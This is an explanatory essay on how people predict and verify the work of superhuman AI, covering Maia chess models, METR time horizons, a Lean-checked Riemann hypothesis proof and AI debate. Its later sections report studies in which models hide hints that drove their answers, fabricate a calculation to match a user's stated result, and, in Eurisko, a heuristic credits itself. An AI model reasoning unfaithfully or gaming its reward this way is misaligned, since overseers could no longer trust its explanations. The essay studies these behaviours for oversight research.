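People can predict a machine's move by assuming it will choose the best one given its goals and information, even if it doesn't think like a person. Dennett applied the same stance to imaginary creatures on another planet, assuming only that natural selection had made them respond sensibly to their needs. A player who can't find the best move can't predict it this way, though even a beginner can predict that Kasparov will win. Dennett also warned that several moves may be equally good, that we may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, and that we can't foresee a design flaw if we assume the design is good.

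Predictions of a machine's results also depend on its goal. If Yudkowsky's friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend's knowledge of the city would make Yudkowsky less likely to arrive on time. Lenat wanted useful heuristics from Eurisko, but one heuristic raised its own score by assigning itself credit for the others. We may know exactly what a system's training rewarded and still not know what the system will pursue in a new situation.

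Even when we have a machine's goal right, our prediction can fail if conditions differ from those of training. Anyone who knew KataGo's goal and record would have expected it to save its ring of stones, but it did not. We also wouldn't expect a chess network that aims to win to reject a checkmate that its middle layers favour.

### A model of what people would do

One way to anticipate a machine's surprising choices is to learn where it departs from people, which requires a good model of human choices. A strong chess engine is a poor model because it looks for the best move, which people often don't play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) found that existing engines predicted human moves badly. They trained a network called Maia on human games, and it did much better.

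Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduce Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. This is the network in which Litman later switched off attention heads. They trained it on fast games from Lichess and gave it both players' ratings along with the position. They tested it on 884,049 positions from other games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and moves made under severe time pressure.

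| Program | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, another network trained on human games, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The first two programs saw only the current position, while the others also received earlier moves or positions. This history helped Maia-3 a good deal, although it hardly matters for finding the best move. People follow plans, so their earlier moves help predict the next one. A score of 57 percent is better than it may sound, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no program could get close to 100.

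Monroe and colleagues conclude that playing strength and compatibility with people need not conflict, because the same design served both purposes. The design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament. But they trained a separate network for each purpose, Maia-3 on human games and Leela's on self-play, so their work doesn't show that a single network can be both very strong and easy for people to predict.

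People predict the next word as they read, and researchers have used language models to explain how those predictions affect reading behaviour. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that these explanations have become worse in recent years as the models have become better at predicting text. They think the models now predict words much better than readers can, because the models have seen far more text and remember it better.

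A model of human decisions can identify which of a stronger machine's choices people wouldn't expect, but it can't predict what the machine will choose. If Maia-3 gives an engine's move a probability of 2 percent for players rated 1500, few such players would have guessed it. We can make this comparison only after the engine has chosen its move, so the method is better for studying past surprises than for predicting the next one. It also needs a large record of human decisions, which most tasks don't have.

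### From one answer to the next

Most people who use a language model see it answer a few questions and then guess what else it can do, much as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 of these guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

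For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs where they did. The changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, to predict many of them. BERT's predictions suggest that people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

People can be badly wrong when they use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. The largest Llama 2 model calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got a plain sum wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football team, but failed a nearly identical puzzle about another player. In both cases, seeing the right answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

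A more capable model can give worse results if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users recognise the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, all its answers will be right. If they trust the second model with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it does at least as well as the first on every question.

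To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with BERT's estimates of people's confidence. The score for each question was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where *b* is the confidence, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets how much wrong answers matter. Setting *α* to 1 represents someone who relies on a model when more than 50 percent sure of it, and 99 represents someone who has to be 99 percent sure. After rescaling the average to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the first setting (0.569) and the worst at the second (0.379).

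The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the difference is tiny, since the best score at the second setting was 0.392, for a much weaker model called Alpaca. The score at that setting almost entirely measures people's average doubt about the model's wrong answers, so their estimated confidence in those answers was a little over 60 percent for both models. The calculation also relied on 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT to simulate people's responses. The result is good evidence that people trust wrong answers too much, but weak evidence that they do so more with larger models.

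In a smaller experiment, participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing which came from people and which from language models. Their confidence was a better guide to other people's results than to the models'. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, though.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people assume whatever is hard for them is hard for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was not correlated with how many people failed it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed. For each additional 10 percent of people who failed a problem, participants' confidence in a correct answer fell by about 6.5 percentage points when predicting a person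 and 3.2 when predicting ChatGPT.

The mistake can be costly. Dreyfuss and Raux selected problems that made it best to use people for the easy ones and ChatGPT for the hard ones:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| ChatGPT does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do the easy problems, ChatGPT the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |

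Participants made 60 choices between a person and the machine, with feedback after each, and then settled on a policy for choosing between them. In the group where the machine had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34 percent chose it for everything, compared with 15 percent in the group where it was presented as a black box. Each group had just under 60 people. This suggests that making a machine seem human can make it harder to predict, because it encourages people to rely on what they know about other people.

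The same habit appears when a question has no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's predictions of an AI system's choices are closer to what people choose than to what the system chooses. Asking the machine to predict its own performance helps only partly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, though most could distinguish to some extent between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail.

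### Measuring difficulty in human time

The missing correlation may not be typical, since it comes from an old model, ChatGPT 3.5, and a single subject, school mathematics. The most influential measure of AI progress is based on the assumption that human difficulty predicts a model's success. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, times skilled people on tasks and then tests how often models complete them. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

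Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method in detail. There are 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Typically about four professionals attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks this gave no usable time, so METR used an expert's figure. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

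log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t),

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and *b* is 0.6. Its chance of success is 77 percent on a 15-minute task, 50 percent on a one-hour task and 23 percent on a four-hour task.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation in this formula with a flexible curve. They found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI over the whole range of tasks. But between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown rapidly over successive models.

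METR has published similar warnings. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. Understanding AI reported that the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Such ranges are wide partly because few of the tasks are still too hard for the newest models, a problem that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges.

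How long a task takes people is also a less reliable guide to whether a particular model will complete it. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A comment on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* points out that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. There were so few long tasks that this could be chance. Still, a manager who gave the model only the 2-to-4-hour tasks would have picked the ones it did worse on.

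Timing people is slow, so *BRIDGE* (2026) works in the other direction and estimates human time from models' results. That can succeed only where tasks that are hard for models are also hard for people, and outside software the match is looser. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs:

| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
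| Hard | 76.3% |
| Medium | 57.4% |
| Easy | 44.4% |

The order is what we would expect. But someone who predicted, for each easy task, that the agents would not find it hard would be right only 55.6 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. The researchers attribute this to the demands of seeing the screen and operating the programs, which people hardly notice.

Mismatches also occur on tasks that people find hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles on which all three human answers were wrong. The researchers checked these puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

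### Demands and training

Two tasks can take a person an hour for different reasons. One may require an obscure fact about chemistry, and the other may require thirty simple steps without a mistake. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates every question on 18 scales, for demands such as knowledge and reasoning, and estimates what level of each demand a model can handle. A model with wide knowledge but unreliable reasoning would probably succeed at the chemistry task and fail the other, even though they are equally difficult when measured by human time.

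They tested this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the questions' text, and the advantage was largest on new kinds of task. This improves on a single measure of difficulty. But people chose the scales, so the method can miss a weakness that nobody thought to measure. For example, nobody would have added a scale for whether stones form a ring before the attack on KataGo.

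Another approach is to ask what the machine's training rewarded. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that language models would have trouble with rare ciphers, which people would not have expected from their own sense of difficulty. They could predict the direction of the effect but not its size, and the approach became less reliable once companies also rewarded correct answers. It is also easier to apply in hindsight. Researchers suspected that self-play had caused KataGo's blind spot only after an attacker had found it.

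### A test that was easy for people

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how quickly such predictions can go out of date. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. (The score takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.)

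By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

In March, models that could do hours of skilled programming unexpectedly failed at simple games. By November models could manage them, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the March failures that the games required a human ability that models lacked and would not soon acquire. The games were just as easy for people in both months, so their ease for people cannot explain the change. It also cannot explain why the same model scored 70.3 percent with one setup and 100 percent with another.

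People can make slightly better predictions by considering how a model was trained. Models had probably had little practice at games without instructions, and a public test gives companies a reason to provide some. People reasoning this way might have expected a low first score followed by improvement, but not a rise to 79 percent in eight months. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from practice on similar games and how much from more general progress.

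Knowing how hard people find tasks is still useful when planning for many of them. Suppose a company has 500 computer tasks that people find easy and 500 that they find hard. If the rates in *OSWorld 2.0* apply, about 222 of the first group and 382 of the second will be hard for its agents. The company can use this forecast to set a budget, but it can't tell from the forecast which 222 of the easy tasks need a person's attention, and it would need new rates for the next model.

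## How can people check reasoning they could not have produced?

Even with a forecast of how often a machine fails, people need to check a particular answer to know whether it is right. They can check the result or the reasoning that led to it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A calculator would confirm the result, but the method is nonsense, and it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Someone who checked only the first result wouldn't know that the method was unreliable.

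For a single answer, people may only need to check the result, and this works however strange the machine's method is. But some results are much easier to check than others.

### Results that need no explanation

Suppose a chess program reports a mate in two, and Black has 25 legal replies to White's first move. A person can confirm the claim by finding a mating move after each reply, whether the program found the first move by search, by guesswork or from a stored position.

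Solved endgames are harder to follow. Programs have built tables giving the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, by working backwards from the possible checkmates. The longest forced win takes 549 moves, and no grandmaster can explain most of them. Nobody could confirm that win by trying all of the defender's replies, but a simple program can check the table by comparing each position with those one move away. If the table gives White a mate in 10, at least one White move must lead to a position where Black is mated in 9. From there, every Black move must lead to a position where White mates in 9 or fewer. If all the entries pass, the wins are genuine. A person can understand these checks without understanding the play.

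Mathematical counterexamples, such as the one Claude Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, are easy to check because a single case refutes a general claim. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, one number could have shown it. But it is true and concerns infinitely many numbers, so proving it required an argument that covered every case, which no list of examples could do.

### A proof of 17 million lines

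Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for some numbers *s* is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of ½. If true, the hypothesis would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard estimate gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate can't be wrong by more than about 550.

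Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, about six weeks after he and Claude began serious work on the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proved an analogous statement in an easier setting. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind by using a polynomial that has each of them as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each point is a root ten times over, there can be at most ten points. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the roots repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

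He published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no full account for people to read. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

A proof in Lean has to justify every step by a rule or by something already proved. Suppose the library contains the rule that if *a* divides *b*, then *a* also divides *b* times any whole number. To prove that 3 divides 6*n*, the author cites this rule with *a* = 3 and *b* = 6 and supplies a proof that 3 divides 6. Lean substitutes the numbers and checks that the result matches the claim. To prove that 3 divides 7*n* in the same way, the author would need a proof that 3 divides 7, which is false, so Lean would reject the step. These checks take no insight, and they are the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

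A small part of Lean called the *kernel* does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Lean also follows fixed logical rules, unlike Claude, which uses patterns learned from data.

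The developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof on 21 November. Their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers the formal wording of the hypothesis as well as the proof. They checked the proof with Lean's own kernel and several other checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The developers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

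Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks. He compiled all the files without error. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. In another checker, five files at first hit a limit on the number of steps, but passed when he raised the limit. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

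### What people still had to confirm

Proof checkers can all work perfectly and still accept a proof of something other than the intended statement. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was right, but said people had to make sure that Lean was verifying what they wanted it to verify, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time, but that is right only about the steps.

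For example, someone could mistakenly state the Riemann hypothesis only for numbers *s* with a real part greater than 1, the only ones for which the sum for the zeta function converges. The function has no zeros there, so "Every zero has a real part of ½" would be true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

In this case, people had written the formal statement before Claude found the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a statement of the hypothesis. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value at 1, and the exclusion prevents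 that choice from affecting the hypothesis.

A mathematician can read that statement in a minute, though the definitions behind it take longer. The checkers then used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal version had been weaker than the hypothesis itself, such a derivation would probably have failed.

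People also had to check the *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, all of which mathematicians rely on every day. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, one allows a choice from any collection that isn't empty, and one lets equivalent objects be treated as the same.

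A later result shows why this matters. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that its Lean code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the published literature. Somebody still has to compare each of them with the theorem it represents. If one says slightly more than its theorem does, the extension could be false although Lean accepts every step. (Alpöge's own proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for what are called Dirichlet L-functions, and that part needs no extra axioms.)

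Hindustan Times had expected that confirming the statement and ruling out gaps and extra assumptions would take weeks, but it took about a day. The formal statement was already in a shared library, and programs could list the axioms. A new conjecture would need a new formal statement, which fewer people would have examined.

### From a verified proof to an understood one

Reading the original proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 26 days to read at the same pace. It keeps the five main theorems and, like the original, passed independent computer checks. The team also released a longer version, of about 300,000 lines, that is meant to be easier to read.

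Rubinstein then explained the main argument in 15 steps. It links prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions, both of which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. Root.cz describes one of the central ideas as building objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Those two properties conflict. For example, the only whole number between −999 and 999 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0. Stepanov's repeated roots work in a similar way, since a nonzero polynomial can't have more roots than its degree allows.

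Others have produced much longer explanations, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has yet reviewed either in full. Lean has checked the proof but not these descriptions of it, so a passage in English could be wrong even though the theorem it describes is right. Alpöge had the same problem with his own note, because he relied on a machine-written summary for the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of them "might make zero sense".

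Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof "doesn't answer at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects this and other reactions. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called what Alpöge released "garbled" and thought he should have prepared a readable account before announcing anything. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. (Granville and Conrad are objecting partly to Alpöge's conduct, which is a separate matter from what the proof is worth.)

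Terence Tao compared the work to strip-mining, which extracts everything valuable and leaves the landscape barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* pairs his remark with a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote that mathematics succeeds when people come to think more clearly. By that standard, a verified proof that nobody has read achieves very little, especially when almost everyone already believed the theorem.

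Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agrees that proof and understanding are now "two quite different things", but he defended Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes his comparison, borrowed from a colleague, with a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge found the volume with the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that mathematicians who understood the proof might be able to build new fields on it, and he expected them to reduce it to under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000. (Alpöge had spoken of 250,000 pages, but later said this number was a joke.)

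Such a reduction has a recent precedent. In October OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later Radziwiłł said he had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, found that the October proof combined many things people had already tried, but the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

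The critics are right about what mathematicians got from the Lean files on the first day. But Rubinstein's 15 steps appeared within about ten days, so it would be a mistake to assume people can never understand the proof. Knowing that an argument is correct also makes it easier to study, because a reader who gets stuck on a step only has to find out why it works.

Before these models existed, people already used computers to check proofs that hardly anyone could follow. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough. He could explain his ideas but was unsure of the details. The check succeeded after half a year. Alpöge, by contrast, was sure of the details but could not explain all the ideas.

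On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, released an unfinished 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on without AI for almost 12 years. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and without major gaps. Readers can ask Masullo what each part is for, but they can't yet be as sure that every step is right.

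The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't accept a computer check alone. It normally requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It has since moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to its "active" ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*.

### Answers that no program can certify

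No one has proved AlphaZero's judgement that White is better after giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop, because the position is too far from the end of the game for anyone to calculate every line. People can test the judgement by having strong programs play on from the position. Suppose White scores 55 points in 100 games, and single results typically vary by about 0.4 around the average. The standard error is then 0.4/√100 = 0.04, so the average of 0.55 is only a little more than one standard error above an even score of 0.5. Showing a real advantage would take many more games. Even then, the test would show only that White does better when those programs play, and programs that share a blind spot could all be wrong.

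A policy recommendation is even harder to check. Suppose a model advises a government to merge two hospitals. The government can't repeat the merger a hundred times, the effects may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether shorter waiting times are worth longer journeys. The government has to decide before it can check the result, and until then it can examine only the model's argument. It therefore matters a great deal whether that argument is what led the model to its advice.

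### Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Many language models write a chain of thought before answering. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Whether a chain is faithful doesn't depend on whether its reasoning is correct. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added by carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

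The usual test is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, did this with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. One hint was to make option A the right answer to every example question in the prompt. Another was to have the user suggest an answer. These hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed that supported a hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

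Many of the explanations sounded reasonable. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a hint, the model correctly explained that the eighteen-yard box is part of football. When the hint favoured "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Someone reading only the second explanation would have looked for a gap in the model's knowledge of football, although the model had explained the term correctly without the hint.

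Those models had not been trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test with two that had. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint to find the cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

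The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a lack of space doesn't explain why they left out the hint. More training with rewards for correct answers at first made Claude mention the hints it used more often, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99 percent of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. Lenat could see how Eurisko's faulty rule credited itself because the rule was written in code he could read, but someone reading these chains of thought would usually have seen no sign of what the models had learned.

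METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) objects that such hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about tasks that require long reasoning. METR therefore made the hints harder to use. For example, a hint might give the answer's place in the list as one more than the remainder when 7 × 13 × 19 is divided by 4. The product is 1,729, the remainder is 1, and the answer is the second option, B. A model that can't do this in one step has to write out the calculation, where a reader can see it. In METR's tests, models almost always revealed their use of a hint when they needed written reasoning to exploit it.

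Both results can be right. Anthropic's experiment shows that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer, while METR's shows that it is hard to leave out a long calculation on which the answer depends. The reply therefore helps most with tasks like extended mathematics, and less with the hospital merger, where a single phrase in the question might lead a model to favour one side without any such calculation. How much a model can do without writing also changes as models improve. Leela's network works out a short mating combination within one calculation and would not need a written record.

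Another test is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. How much the models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the larger models relied on it less. This fits METR's explanation, because a more capable model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. All these experiments used older models, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often current models leave something out.

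### Comparing the text with the activations

Researchers can also look for the reasoning in a model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, asked the same model to calculate 5 × cos(23,423) and round down, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model can't compute that cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gave an answer of 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3.

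From the text alone, 0.8 looks like an arithmetic error. The activations showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 the user had given, dividing it by 5 to get the value it needed. When the researchers gave the model a square root it could calculate, the activations matched the written steps.

This kind of evidence can therefore expose a false explanation that reads well, but it is much less complete than a formal proof. Lean checks every step of a proof, while researchers see only the parts of a model's calculation that their methods can detect and they can interpret. Finding that a model used the hint is strong evidence against its written account, but the account may still be false if they find nothing.

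### Weaker judges and stronger advisers

A person who can't check an argument alone can ask an expert to look for flaws in it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this for AI in *AI safety via debate*. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

Chess shows why a debate between two advisers could let people check reasoning they could not have produced. Suppose one adviser says that a rook sacrifice wins for White, and a club player must decide whether to believe it. Even two moves ahead, there are far more sequences than the player could examine. A second adviser, trying to prove the first wrong, names Black's best defence. The first gives White's answer, and so on. The player now has to follow only one line. If the best defence fails, the weaker ones fail too, and if the second adviser picked a poor defence, that was the adviser's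 mistake.

In theory, debate lets a judge settle much harder problems. A judge who can do only short calculations and hears from one adviser can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes finding the winner in many board games of limited length. The result assumes that both debaters argue perfectly.

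In a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, a network that saw only six pixels of a picture recognised the digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a strong language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not see the story. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because it is easier to argue well for an answer that the story supports.

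Part of this success came from a simple program that marked which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. A judge who couldn't trust either debater could still trust those quotations, much as a mathematician can trust a step that Lean has accepted. A debate about merging hospitals would have some facts that could be checked this way, such as the number of beds, but no text that contains the right answer.

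Hearing both sides also helps the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as advisers and judges. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended these tests to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate again did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read a text that the judges had not. This comparison gave mixed results when the judges could see everything the debaters saw but were less capable.

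Chess is a case of the second kind, since even a weak player can see the whole position. Suppose the debate about the rook sacrifice ends in a fortress, with White a bishop and a pawn ahead. One adviser says that White is winning, and the other says that White can never make progress. A judge who knows only how to count pieces will pick the wrong adviser, even after following every move of the line.
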